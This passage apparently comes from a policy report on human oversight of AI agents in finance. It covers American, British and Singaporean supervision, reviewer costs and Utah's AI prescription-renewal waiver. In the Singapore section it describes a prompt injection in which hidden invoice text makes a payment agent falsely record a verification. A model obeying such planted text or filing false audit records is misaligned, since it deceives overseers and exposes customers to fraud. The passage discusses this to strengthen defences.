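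By October, all three federal agencies were asking more specific questions, according to another Reuters report, *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026). They asked what limits banks placed on agents, who monitored and approved the agents' actions, whether people remained involved in important decisions, and how a bank could shut an agent down. Asking these questions comes close to asking whether a bank has formal human oversight.

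On 4 November the OCC gave its examiners a framework for such questions, *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title is the Trump administration's new term for AI. The law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific framework from a federal bank regulator. The framework mainly covers the generative and agentic systems that the April guidance left out.

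The OCC distinguishes prior approval from live monitoring but does not prescribe either for a particular use. A bank may choose based on the possible harm, how easily it can reverse an action, how independently the agent works and how many decisions the agent makes. *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, in the National Law Review, predicts that examiners will look more closely at real-time credit decisions and agents that make payments.

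The OCC also distinguishes formal from effective oversight. A reviewer needs the expertise, information, authority and capacity to reject or stop what a system does, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks' Use of "Super Intelligence"*. Someone who only clicks to approve each loan may not provide meaningful oversight.

A bank could put most of this into practice by writing down what its agent may do and who can stop it. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's view that action outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure "even when the resulting output or action appears reasonable". For example, if a bank allows an agent only to assess new loans and the agent raises an existing customer's credit limit, that could be a control failure even if the customer can easily afford the extra credit.

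The framework still creates no duties. The OCC describes what a bank "may" or "could" do, and does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. It also covers only institutions the OCC supervises. State supervisors have prepared their own questions, documents and risk tiers, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). These materials may reach many more banks than the OCC's framework, because state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks. According to PYMNTS's *Exam Prep*, even a bank that claims to use no AI may have to show examiners its lists of software and vendors, since a vendor may have added AI in a routine update.

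### Whether the exclusion left banks without direction

Critics of the April guidance argue that the agencies removed an established framework just as banks needed one for agents. An opinion article, American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, complains that bankers must now sort out many concerns about agents on their own. This criticism was fair in April, when a bank knew that it had to control its loan agent but not whether an examiner would accept a review of a weekly sample of refusals or expect a person to approve each one. Singapore's agent-specific framework also shows that it is possible to write guidance for agents despite the pace of change.

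Others consider the existing duties sufficient, at least as a starting point. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, a June opinion article in American Banker, argues that banks must still address the risks of AI that the guidance excludes. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that supervisors already have some tools for checking that these systems operate safely.

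Both sides have a point, because general duties make a bank responsible without specifying how much oversight is enough. The OCC's framework now gives national banks a better idea of what examiners may ask, but the banks must still decide how many reviewers to hire, which is often the expensive part.

### What the exclusion can tell us about regulatory pressure

The exclusion appears to be a good test of whether regulatory pressure leads banks to have people oversee AI agents. Between April and November, banks had no federal guidance written for agents, but they kept their specialists and could still lose money. If they continued assigning people to oversee agents, they must have had a reason other than that guidance.

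There is very little public evidence of what individual banks have changed since April. The Reuters reports describe what supervisors asked, but not how banks answered. They suggest that banks are adopting agents quickly, and Michael Woodbridge, a cybersecurity partner at the accounting firm Grant Thornton, told Reuters that adoption often outpaces controls. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026) cites the OCC's expectation that banks may extend agents to material financial decisions. Neither source shows how many banks have assigned people to oversee agents, and this spring's surveys of bank controls cannot show what has changed since April either.

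The test is also weak because banks remained under pressure to name an overseer. Examiners can apply that pressure by asking who the overseer is, and by June they were reportedly doing so. A bank that expects the question at its next examination has a good reason to prepare an answer, whether or not the guidance covers AI agents.

Banks also have a history of treating optional guidance as binding. When the agencies proposed to replace their 2023 guidance on vendors, they said that banks had often read it as prescriptive and that some had applied heightened oversight to every vendor regardless of risk, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance*. In 2025, the OCC had to clarify that its model risk guidance did not require community banks to validate their models every year. This is fairly strong evidence that supervisors can influence banks without a binding rule.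 It means the agencies' promise not to criticise banks for ignoring the new guidance may change less than they intend.

Habit and existing staff probably matter too, but both are partly a product of earlier regulation. Large banks had 15 years under SR 11-7, issued in 2011, to hire validators, build inventories and get used to independent challenge. If such a bank now adds its loan agent to the same inventory and assigns it to the same validators, the 2011 guidance may explain the decision, but current guidance on agents does not. A welfare office without such a team would have to start from scratch.

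Bank supervision may be getting weaker. According to Mondaq's *2025 Wrap-Up Of Supervisory Changes At Federal Banking Agencies*, the OCC and the FDIC proposed in 2025 to set a higher bar for formal findings against banks, while staff cuts left the agencies with fewer experienced examiners. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that in October 2026 Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to scrap recent policies of this kind because they could obstruct oversight of AI risks. Examiners may therefore have less power to act on what they learn about agents, even if they ask banks more questions about them.

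Liability could make up for some of this. A bank loses its own money if an agent approves bad loans, and it could also be sued over the agent's decisions. The first of the American Banker opinion articles cites a 978% rise in American lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but this is weak evidence of the risk to banks, because the figure is not specific to them and such lawsuits were rare in 2021. Wrongly refused applicants probably pose even less of a legal threat, because many of them will never learn that the agent made a mistake.

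Regulatory pressure therefore plausibly still explains why banks oversee agents, but it seems to work more through examinations and old routines than through rules about agents. A better test would compare national banks, whose examiners now have the OCC's framework, with state-chartered banks of similar size that use agents for the same decisions. If both groups assign overseers equally often, the framework is probably not why they do it.

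## Named senior managers and AI decisions in British finance

American examiners ask a bank who oversees its AI agents. British regulators go further and can fine or ban the senior manager responsible for an agent's work. Their powers come from the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which Parliament introduced for banks in 2016, after few senior bankers had faced personal consequences for the financial crisis. The regime has covered insurers since 2018 and most other financial firms since 2019.

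Two regulators enforce the regime. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) supervises how firms treat their customers and behave in markets. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, supervises the financial soundness of banks, insurers and the largest investment firms. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that Britain, unlike some other countries, has no AI-specific regulations for these regulators to apply. A manager's duties are tied to an area of business and stay the same if the firm gives the work to an agent, so an exclusion like the one in the American model guidance would make little difference to those duties.

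### From a restricted account to the responsible manager

Suppose a bank's AI agent looks for accounts criminals use to move stolen money. It reads payments, compares them with each customer's history and restricts suspicious accounts without staff approval. After an update by its supplier, the agent mistakes salaries from a new payroll company for stolen money. One Friday evening it restricts 400 accounts, leaving customers unable to pay their rent or buy food. The bank may not be able to tell them why, because the law limits what it can reveal about suspected money laundering.

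The bank had to decide long before that Friday who would answer for such an error. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in consumer finance for the FCA's board, explains that a firm gives each key area of its business to a senior manager and applies for the regulator's approval of that person. A statement of responsibilities specifies what the manager is accountable for. Suppose the chief operations officer's statement covers the systems that restrict accounts, and another manager is responsible for the bank's controls against money laundering. Both could have to answer for the error if they never agreed who would watch the agent.

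The certification part of the regime covers less senior staff who could do significant harm, such as those who approve trading algorithms. The bank itself has to check every year that they are fit for their jobs.

A wrong restriction does not automatically make the chief operations officer liable. The regulator generally has to prove that the bank broke a rule, that she was responsible for the activity and that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent or stop the breach. Parliament originally planned to make managers prove they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea in 2016. In this example, the bank may have broken the FCA's Consumer Duty, which requires firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

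Investigators would then look at what she did before and after that Friday. Her case would be stronger if she had required the supplier to announce its updates, made sure staff tested them on old cases, and put someone with the power to stop the agent on weekend duty. It would be weaker if nobody saw Friday night's complaints until Monday, or if she had ignored a similar fault in the spring.

She would also need the right figures. Suppose the agent checks 1 million accounts a month, of which 1,000 belong to criminals. It catches 900 of those and wrongly restricts only 0.5% of the 999,000 honest customers, which is 4,995 accounts. About 85% of the 5,895 restricted accounts therefore belong to honest people. If a reviewer needs 10 minutes for each restricted account, checking them all takes about 980 hours a month, which is full-time work for six or seven people. The chief operations officer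 has the authority to hire that many reviewers and a junior reviewer does not, which is a strong argument for holding someone senior responsible.

If she failed to take reasonable steps, the regulator can fine her any amount, censure her publicly, suspend or restrict her approval, or ban her from senior roles in finance. FCA rules forbid the bank from paying an FCA fine for her. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can also go to prison for up to seven years, if she knew of the risk and her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected. That offence is very unlikely to apply to a case involving 400 restricted accounts.

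The customers receive nothing from her fine. They would have to complain to the bank and then, if necessary, to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can order compensation without deciding whether any manager was at fault.

### Penalties so far

No British regulator appears to have publicly penalised a senior manager over an AI system. This is hard to confirm, because regulators usually keep investigations private until they end, and a decision about weak "systems and controls" might not highlight the role of AI.

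The closest precedent is probably an ordinary IT failure. In April 2018 the bank TSB moved its customers' records to a new computer platform, and many of its 5.2 million customers had trouble using their accounts. The FCA and the PRA fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In April 2023 the PRA also fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not taking reasonable steps to ensure that TSB managed its outsourcing properly. Among other things, he had not made sure that TSB got enough assurance that its main supplier was ready to run the platform. A manager who accepts a supplier's word that an agent is safe could be in a similar position.

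The manager was fined five years after the TSB failure. At that pace, a serious AI failure in 2025 would lead to a published penalty in about 2030, so the lack of cases is weak evidence that managers are safe from penalties. It also leaves them with no example of what a regulator considers reasonable steps when overseeing an AI agent.

### How often AI makes the decision

The Bank of England and the FCA published their third survey of AI in financial firms, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services*, in November 2024. It covered 118 firms, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*. The Stack's *UK banks deploy fully autonomous AI models despite systemic risk* reports that 55% of the AI uses in the survey involved some automated decision-making, and about 2% were fully autonomous. Roughly a quarter of the 55% could make a range of decisions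 alone but needed a person for critical or ambiguous ones.

The newest edition, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), came out on 26 October 2026. Of its 196 respondents, 86% used AI, compared with 75% in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises caution in comparing these figures, because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed, and most of the detailed results come from only 105 firms. The survey was voluntary, according to Burges Salmon's *Keeping an eye on AI in financial services* (2026), so firms that use little AI may have been less likely to take part.

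Of the 105 firms, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. Only 2%, or about two firms, reported agents with broad autonomy. This figure is not comparable with the 2% from 2024, which is a share of AI uses rather than of firms. Neither Legal 500 nor Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) gives a newer share of uses with automated decisions, so the 55% and 2% figures still date from 2024, and agents have spread a great deal since then.

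Lewis Silkin also reports that fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments, even counting planned agents. So an agent that restricts accounts by itself is probably still unusual in British finance, at least among the firms that responded.

### The Treasury Committee's criticism and the replies

On 20 January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee, which scrutinises the financial regulators, published a report accusing them of a "wait and see" approach that could let AI harm consumers or destabilise markets, according to Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026). The Committee called for AI-specific stress tests. It also asked the FCA for guidance by the end of the year on what consumer protection rules require of firms that use AI and how well a senior manager must understand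 the firm's systems. According to A&O Shearman's *UK Treasury Committee report expresses concern over current approach to AI*, the guidance should also cover the level of assurance that regulators expect from those managers.

The Bank of England rejected the criticism, and its deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), disputes the phrase "wait and see" in her letter *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. The Committee published the replies on 16 April. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says It Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reports that the Bank was using scenario analysis and simulations to test for risks including whether AI might lead to "herding", in which many firms act the same way at once. This is a reasonable answer about market shocks, but it would not help the chief operations officer work out how well she must understand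 her agent.

That question was mainly for the FCA, and Mills took it up in July. He found broad support for the regime, and no firm asked him to change its accountability model, but firms did want clearer guidance on reasonable steps. In his view, the regime works well when AI helps people with a task or recommends what to do. Oversight becomes harder when AI prepares an action that a person only has to authorise, as in prior approval. It is hardest under live monitoring, where the manager is still clearly accountable but may struggle to show that anyone had meaningful control.

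On 19 October 2026 the FCA published *AI in financial services*, a collection of good and poor practice. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, good practice includes trained oversight staff, continuous monitoring, clear routes for reporting problems and human oversight that is more than a formality. Some firms had deployed AI before deciding who would govern it. When problems appeared, their staff had no clear way to challenge a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability.

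Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) notes that the FCA's guidance does not create new regulatory expectations. But Mondaq expects the FCA to want an explanation of who oversees a model from day to day and who is ultimately accountable for its use. A bank that can answer both questions meets some of the requirements of formal human oversight, but it also has to give the day-to-day overseer power to act.

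BCLP lawyer David Rundle (2026) complains that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what regulators expect. The complaint seems fair in the case of the chief operations officer, who now knows that she needs trained reviewers and a way for them to raise the alarm, but doesn't know whether checking a weekly sample of restrictions is enough. The FCA wants firms to apply its examples in proportion to their size and risks. This also has an advantage, because a fixed minimum could encourage a bank with a dangerous agent to do no more than a bank with a harmless one.

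The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework for agents in finance, covering their identity, the authority that customers or firms delegate to them, and accountability for what they do. On 30 October the FCA and three other regulators issued a joint statement on personal agents, which act for individual users. According to Legal 500's summary, the regulators' position is that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

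### Disagreement about who should be responsible

Many financial firms around the world would not put primary responsibility for AI on the regulated firm. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report*, published by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in April 2026, covers 628 organisations in 151 jurisdictions. They are 203 financial technology firms, 149 traditional financial institutions, 146 AI vendors and 130 central banks and other regulators. The survey covers only finance, so it cannot show whether banks differ from hospitals or welfare offices.

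The regulators' most common view (38%) was that the regulated institution should bear primary responsibility. Only 18% of financial firms agreed. Firms most often preferred to decide case by case (35%), and 22% favoured shared accountability, compared with 9% of regulators.

Banks understandably want the supplier to pay when an update goes wrong, because they often cannot inspect the model underneath an agent they buy. A British bank can try to negotiate this in the contract, but it still has its duties to the FCA. Deciding liability case by case is also a serious problem for oversight, since nobody has a strong reason to hire reviewers until they know they will have to answer for the errors.

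Traditional institutions were also more worried than regulators about losing human oversight, by 60% to 42%. The Cambridge researchers pair this worry with "collective forgetting", which presumably means that staff lose skills they no longer use, so some respondents may have been thinking more about skills than oversight. The gap may exist because firms see how little their reviewers catch, or because regulators expect firms to keep control.

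### Whether personal liability leads to oversight that works

Mills makes a good argument for holding managers personally liable. A firm racing to adopt AI might treat fines as a cost of growing quickly, but a manager who could lose her career has more reason to object. A welfare office usually has no outside regulator that can ban its managers, which is relevant to Australia's automated welfare debts.

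However, a manager can protect herself without protecting customers. Investigators may judge her steps years later, largely from records, so a signed approval and a supplier's certificate would both help her defence even if nobody ever looked at a restricted account. Her statement of responsibilities does not by itself provide formal human oversight of the agent. She still has to give someone the job of checking restrictions and the power to lift them.

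The 2026 survey gives some support to this concern. Lewis Silkin reports that 94% of respondents had firm-wide AI policies and 84% had a central forum for AI governance or model risk. Human approval and other checks before deployment were common, but continuous monitoring and periodic review were much rarer. An approval before launch gives the manager a document to show, whereas monitoring costs money every month and may turn up problems she has to fix. Only 24% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding of systems from outside suppliers, compared with 77% for systems they had built themselves. Legal 500 reports that 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contracts for the most important external systems.

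Other explanations are more innocent. Many of these systems are new, so some may not have reached their first review. A firm also cannot easily monitor a model it can't inspect. Documents can also help with oversight itself, because without a log of what the agent did, nobody could find the 400 customers.

Liability can also lead a manager to favour the wrong kind of error. British banks generally have to reimburse customers tricked into paying fraudsters, up to £85,000 per claim, and the FCA has fined several banks tens of millions of pounds for weak controls against financial crime. Wrongly restricting an account usually costs the bank much less. The manager may therefore be safer with an agent that restricts too many honest customers than with one that misses a few criminals, unless the FCA treats wrongful restrictions just as seriously.

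Personal liability probably makes British firms more careful about what they let agents do and more likely to record who approved each agent. Very few firms have broadly autonomous agents, which is consistent with this, although firms may be holding back because agents are unreliable. There is much less evidence that liability helps firms catch errors once an agent is running. The FCA wants firms to report significant AI failures and near misses. If those reports include how many restrictions staff reversed and how long customers waited, they would be far better evidence than another count of written policies.

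## How Singapore's framework checks a bank agent's actions before they are carried out

Singapore has published a design for checks that might prevent an AI agent from harming bank customers, whereas British regulators leave firms to design their own checks and can punish a manager after harm occurs. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, developed the design with eight financial and payments companies and released it on 3 July 2026 as a white paper, *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR). Runtime is the moment when an agent tries to do something, such as send a payment.

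### What binds a bank in Singapore

MAS issues legally binding requirements as notices. A bank that ignores one of its guidelines commits no offence, but MAS can count this against the bank when it assesses the bank's risk. The white paper has less force than the guidelines. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) points out that it is neither regulatory guidance nor a supervisory expectation, and does not anticipate either.

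MAS set out its actual expectations in its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management, issued on 7 October 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. American supervisors had excluded agents from their guidance on models six months earlier.

Firms have up to two years to comply. The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* reports that they should meet one set of expectations from 7 October 2027 and the rest by 7 October 2028. The 2027 set covers board oversight and an inventory of the firm's AI. The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools* adds that the inventory should include the people accountable for each system. The 2028 set includes human oversight,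 sufficient staff skills and technical infrastructure, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *金管局发布AI风险管理指引 机构用第三方AI须担主责*. In early 2028, a bank that has named the person accountable for its payment agent could therefore be on schedule without having assigned anyone to check the payments.

MAS wants controls to match the risk. A firm that uses AI only to proofread emails or summarise internal meetings needs only basic policies, such as a ban on entering client information. Credit decisions need much stricter controls, and The Straits Times quotes MAS's concern that AI may unfairly deny people financial services.

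The guidelines contain little that is specific to agents, and MAS plans to consult the industry in 2027 on what more it should provide. Its chairman, Gan Kim Yong, has described SAFR as a potential approach in the meantime, according to Fintech News Singapore. Charltons Quantum's *Singapore*, which was published by a law firm, argues that MAS's voluntary papers tend to become supervisory expectations, starting with its 2018 principles on fairness and accountability in AI. It advises firms to assume that inspectors will ask about SAFR. Law firms benefit when clients worry about inspections, but the prediction is plausible because American banks also treated optional guidance as binding.

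Singapore's national framework for AI agents, which covers more than finance, is also voluntary. In May 2026 the opposition politician Sylvia Lim asked in Parliament what would lead the government to turn it into enforceable standards for high-risk sectors, according to the digital ministry (MDDI, 2026).

### One payment to a new supplier

Suppose a manufacturer lets its bank's AI agent pay invoices of up to S$80,000. The agent receives an invoice for S$50,000 from a supplier it has never paid before and prepares a transfer. SAFR is meant for agents like this one, which act by themselves. Fintech News Singapore also gives the examples of submitting trading orders and approving credit applications.

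Before any money moves, the agent has to submit a governance envelope, which Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes as a single record of what the agent intends to do, why, and what evidence supports the decision. For this payment, it would contain the amount, the recipient's account, the invoice, and a list of the data the agent looked up and the checks it ran.

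The bank's software first checks that the agent is on a register of approved agents. If a criminal's program is posing as the payment agent, or an employee has connected an experimental agent without registering it, this check should stop the payment. It does not protect against forged invoices, because a registered agent can still treat a forged invoice as genuine.

The software then finds the controls that apply to the payment, which come from the bank's own policies, regulation, product rules and the customer's instructions. *SAFR Assumes You Have Treblle* (Boksic, 2026) explains that some are ordinary controls, such as spending limits, which a payment either passes or fails. The S$50,000 transfer is under the S$80,000 limit, so it passes. Other controls are specific to AI, such as checking whether the agent's evidence is good enough, and the software can often only estimate the answer.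 For example, one invoice from an unknown company is fairly weak evidence that the manufacturer owes that company money.

The bank also needs limits on total payments. A fraudster who wants S$240,000 can send four invoices for S$60,000 each, and every payment will fall below the S$80,000 limit. A monthly limit on the total the agent pays any one recipient would catch this, but only if someone at the bank thought to include it.

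Next, a component called the disposition engine decides what happens to the payment. It can deny the payment, escalate it to a person, execute it automatically or "observe" it, which presumably means letting it through while watching it more closely. Boksic lists the factors that go into this decision:

- **Reversibility:** the bank may not get the money back once the recipient has withdrawn it.
- **Financial materiality:** S$50,000 may be trivial to the bank but a month's wages for several of the manufacturer's workers.
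- **Severity for the customer:** the manufacturer may be unable to pay its real suppliers.
- **Regulatory sensitivity:** the new recipient could be laundering money.
- **Novelty or anomaly:** the agent has never paid this company.

A cautious bank would escalate this payment. If the agent had paid the same supplier S$50,000 every month for three years, the bank would probably let it go through automatically. Each bank configures its own rulebook, so two banks could both follow SAFR while one escalates every payment to a new recipient and the other escalates only those above S$100,000.

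Once the bank escalates the payment, an officer has to approve it before the money leaves. The white paper criticises current practice, in which an escalation is often just "a notification, an email alert, or a dashboard flag", with no deadline or audit record. Under SAFR, the officer would receive the envelope, with the evidence in a standard format.

An officer who reads only the envelope can still approve a fraud. If the invoice contains hidden text instructing the agent to falsely record that it has confirmed the account number with the supplier, the envelope will look complete. According to Boksic, the white paper acknowledges that an attacker could make an agent submit a false but internally consistent record. He recommends comparing the envelope with an independent record of what the agent did. His employer, Treblle, sells software that makes such records, but the advice is sensible.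 The officer could also phone the supplier on a number that did not come from the invoice.

Finally, the bank stores the envelope, the customer's instructions, the rules it applied, the outcome, the reasons and the time each stage took, even for payments it denies. Staff can add to this audit log, but they cannot change an old entry without leaving a trace. If the supplier turns out not to exist, investigators can work out whether the agent, the rulebook or the officer failed.

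The log could also help a bank notice officers who approve payments without checking them. *Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes tracking how long reviews take and how often reviewers change anything, though it does so for people who review code written by AI. An officer who approves 200 new recipients in a row, at four seconds each, is probably approving them without phoning anyone to check.

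Outsiders cannot see most of these checks. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) criticises relying on runtime controls alone, because no outside party can inspect the limits they enforce. It proposes that a firm also declare what its agent may do and how good the evidence for those limits is. MAS can presumably ask a bank for its rulebook, but the manufacturer may not know that its bank lets the agent pay new recipients up to S$100,000 without anyone's approval.

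### Whether a coded check is human oversight

Charltons Quantum describes SAFR's checkpoint as taking the place of a human approver. That is accurate for most payments, since SAFR is meant to let software clear the routine ones. But software that compares a payment with a limit is not formal human oversight, so the bank still has to assign people to handle escalations, monitor the agent or review its log.

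The software is much better than people at some of this work because it can compare every payment with every limit, without the mistakes people make when they are bored. But it checks only the factors its designers thought to include, and a new kind of fraud may look ordinary on all of them.

SAFR also gives a lot of power to whoever writes the rules. An officer who wrongly approves one payment costs a customer S$50,000, but an employee who raises the review threshold for new recipients from S$10,000 to S$100,000 lets thousands of payments through without an officer's review. A bank should therefore review changes to the rulebook at least as carefully as it reviews payments. Similarly, Kang's proposal for AI-written code requires a person to agree before an AI system writes code that changes a bank's threshold for approving credit, and again before the bank uses that code.

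SAFR's co-developers were Ant International, Circle, HSBC, JPMorganChase, Manulife, Mastercard, OCBC and Visa, according to PYMNTS's *Your Bank’s AI Agent May Need a Permission Slip*. These companies know how payments fail, but they also save money when software rather than a person approves a payment, so they unsurprisingly left the thresholds to each institution.

### What Singapore's banks use agents for

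Singapore's three big local banks, DBS, OCBC and UOB, are reorganising work around AI agents in wealth advice, customer onboarding, identity checks, compliance and operations, according to The Business Times' *The rise of the 'digital colleague'?*. DBS's chief executive, Tan Su Shan, has said AI will eliminate parts of jobs and let employees take on more valuable work. OCBC expects roles to "naturally evolve and change".

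These statements describe the jobs agents do, but not where staff must approve an agent's actions. One bank's onboarding agent might collect a customer's documents and leave the decision to an employee, while another's might open the account itself. Both banks could truthfully say that they use agents for onboarding, although the first would have prior approval and the second might have no human oversight at all.

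Companies have already applied SAFR to agents that review documents and write assessments in wealth management, and to agents that draft material for staff in client engagement. People presumably still decide what to do with the results. In payments and treasury operations, however, an agent can execute routine transactions within limits set in advance.

Bryan Keasberry of Fenergo, which sells compliance software, told The Business Times that many banks are still testing AI in controlled environments. He thinks it is harder to get risk, compliance and business teams to agree on how much human review each decision needs than to build the technology. If he is right, overseeing agents takes not only engineers but also someone with the authority to settle disagreements, such as when a sales team wants accounts opened in five minutes and a compliance team wants to read every file.

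### Who chooses the decisions that need a person

In October 2026 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, finalised 12 recommended practices for adopting AI responsibly. They are not binding on banks or national regulators. The Greek trade publication Infocom reports that the FSB strengthened its advice on agents after the June draft, partly because of comments on the draft and financial firms' growing interest in agents.

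Under the final practices, a financial institution should set specific conditions for when an agent must ask for human approval, based on the risk of each use. How closely people oversee a system should also depend on how important the use is, how independently the AI acts, how complex it is and how well people can explain its results. For the payment agent, a bank might set a rule that a person must approve any payment above S$10,000 to a first-time recipient, and SAFR would give the bank a way to enforce it.

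The FSB also dropped a recommendation to treat AI systems as "synthetic employees". It now stresses that agents reason differently from people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. The comparison with employees has some merit, since a bank should give both an agent and a new clerk limited permissions and a supervisor. But it can mislead the supervisor. A clerk who has paid 5,000 invoices correctly will probably ask about a strange one. An agent with the same record, told to avoid late fees, might pay an invoice before the goods arrive because nobody told it that delivery mattered. If the bank runs 300 copies of that agent, they may all make the same mistake on the same day.

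The Bank of Thailand gives banks less choice. According to Kang, its 2025 policy on AI risk requires human participation or oversight whenever AI performs a "strategic function", such as approving credit, opening accounts, or approving deposits, withdrawals or transfers. MAS singles out credit decisions for stricter controls but lets each institution decide which controls are proportionate.

The Thai policy would cover the S$50,000 payment because it is a transfer. An officer would not necessarily have to approve it, since the wording allows either participation or oversight, and a bank could argue that live monitoring is oversight. A strict reading would be unworkable for transfers because no bank can have a person approve every small payment. But under a looser reading, a bank may be able to refuse a loan without anyone reviewing the decision until the applicant complains.

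A regulator's list still has one clear advantage over a bank's own triggers, because a bank can relax triggers it wrote itself, although its supervisor may object. A Thai bank, for example, cannot remove all human involvement from credit approval just because reviewers have become expensive.

### The cost of reviewers

Reviewers may well be the most expensive part of running an agent. In the Business Times opinion article *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan cites an estimate by the consulting firm McKinsey that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the running costs that rise with the amount of work for a bank's customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text for which AI suppliers charge, made up another 20 to 25%.

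Suppose such an agent costs S$1 per customer query, of which 72 cents pay for oversight and 23 cents for tokens. Halving the price of tokens would save 11.5 cents, while halving the number of queries people review would save 36 cents if all reviews take equally long. As tokens get cheaper, oversight becomes a larger share of the total cost, so a manager looking for savings has more reason to cut human review first.

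Pan concludes that banks should limit human approval to cases where it matters, such as suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new recipients. He works for MongoDB, a database company that benefits when banks automate more, and he accepts that the percentages will differ for other kinds of work. His basic point is still right, because an officer who has to approve 500 harmless address changes will have less time to check the S$50,000 payment.

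The difficulty is that the bank decides which cases matter, and its costs differ from its customers' costs. A review pays for itself when

chance of an error × chance that the reviewer catches it × loss from the error > cost of the review.

Suppose the agent is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer catches half of its errors and each review costs S$4. The bank then saves money by reviewing only if an average error costs it more than S$800. If an error costs the bank S$100 in handling complaints and the customer S$2,000, each review prevents an average loss of 50 cents for the bank and S$10 for the customer. The combined benefit exceeds the S$4 cost, but the bank loses S$3.50 on each review. If the bank had to compensate the customer in full, each review would prevent an average loss to the bank of S$10.50, and it would keep the reviewers even if no rule required human approval.

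A bank that wants to require prior approval for fewer actions should first show that the agent rarely makes mistakes. For AI-written code, Kang suggests that a bank may relax its oversight after at least 20 consecutive clean releases if there were no anomalies, reviewers rejected fewer than 5% and the compliance team agrees. Twenty would be far too few for payments, because an agent that gets 14% of payments wrong still has about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right.

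To be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, the bank would have to check about 3,000 consecutive payments properly and find no errors. At six minutes each, the checks would take one reviewer 300 hours, or 40 working days. A large bank can easily spare that much staff time. It would have to repeat much of the checking whenever the supplier changes the model or the bank gives the agent a new kind of payment, because the old results may no longer apply.

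## Utah's trial of prescription renewal by AI

A bank can largely decide for itself when it has checked enough of its agent's payments to stop approving each one, but American law normally allows only a licensed professional to authorise a prescription. Utah has suspended this rule for Doctronic, a company whose AI agent renews prescriptions for long-term conditions. Physicians approve every renewal at first, and the company may then reduce their review in stages while it reports its results to the state.

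Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can temporarily adjust how an existing rule applies to an AI product, but only together with the agency that regulates the industry. Here that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing, which licenses physicians. The terms of the waiver are in the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite its title. The waiver runs for 12 months, and the state may extend it once by up to 12 more. The first 12 months ended on 24 October 2026, and the state does not appear to have announced whether it extended the waiver.

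### The medicines and the waived rules

The agreement covers 192 medicines, including the blood pressure drug lisinopril, the antidepressant sertraline, contraceptive pills and vitamin E. Doctronic may renew them for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed them. It may not start a new medicine, change a treatment or renew controlled substances.

The list appears to include drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, although the state AI office writes in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026) that the list excludes them. It includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose physicians normally adjust using blood tests, and the memorandum proposes requiring blood tests for several other drugs on the list.

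The licensing division promised not to act against Doctronic for practising without a licence, as long as the company keeps to the agreement. The AI also counts as meeting several duties of telehealth providers if it follows the agreed procedure. The division extended the waiver to any physician who serves only as the named prescriber and has no direct contact with the patient. A physician can therefore be named on a prescription they never looked at without risking their licence. Federal law still applies in full, because a state cannot waive it.

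### From the pill bottle to the pharmacy

Suppose a 79-year-old man takes apixaban, a blood thinner, to prevent a stroke, and has no refills left. He opens a free account, proves his identity and photographs his pill bottle. The AI reads the label and compares it with his record at Surescripts, a network that holds prescription histories. It then asks why he takes the drug, whether it is working, what else he takes, and whether he has had side effects, new illnesses or recent laboratory tests. If it considers a renewal appropriate, it sends the prescription to his pharmacy, labelled as coming from an AI. During the trial's first phase, a physician must approve the prescription before it is sent.

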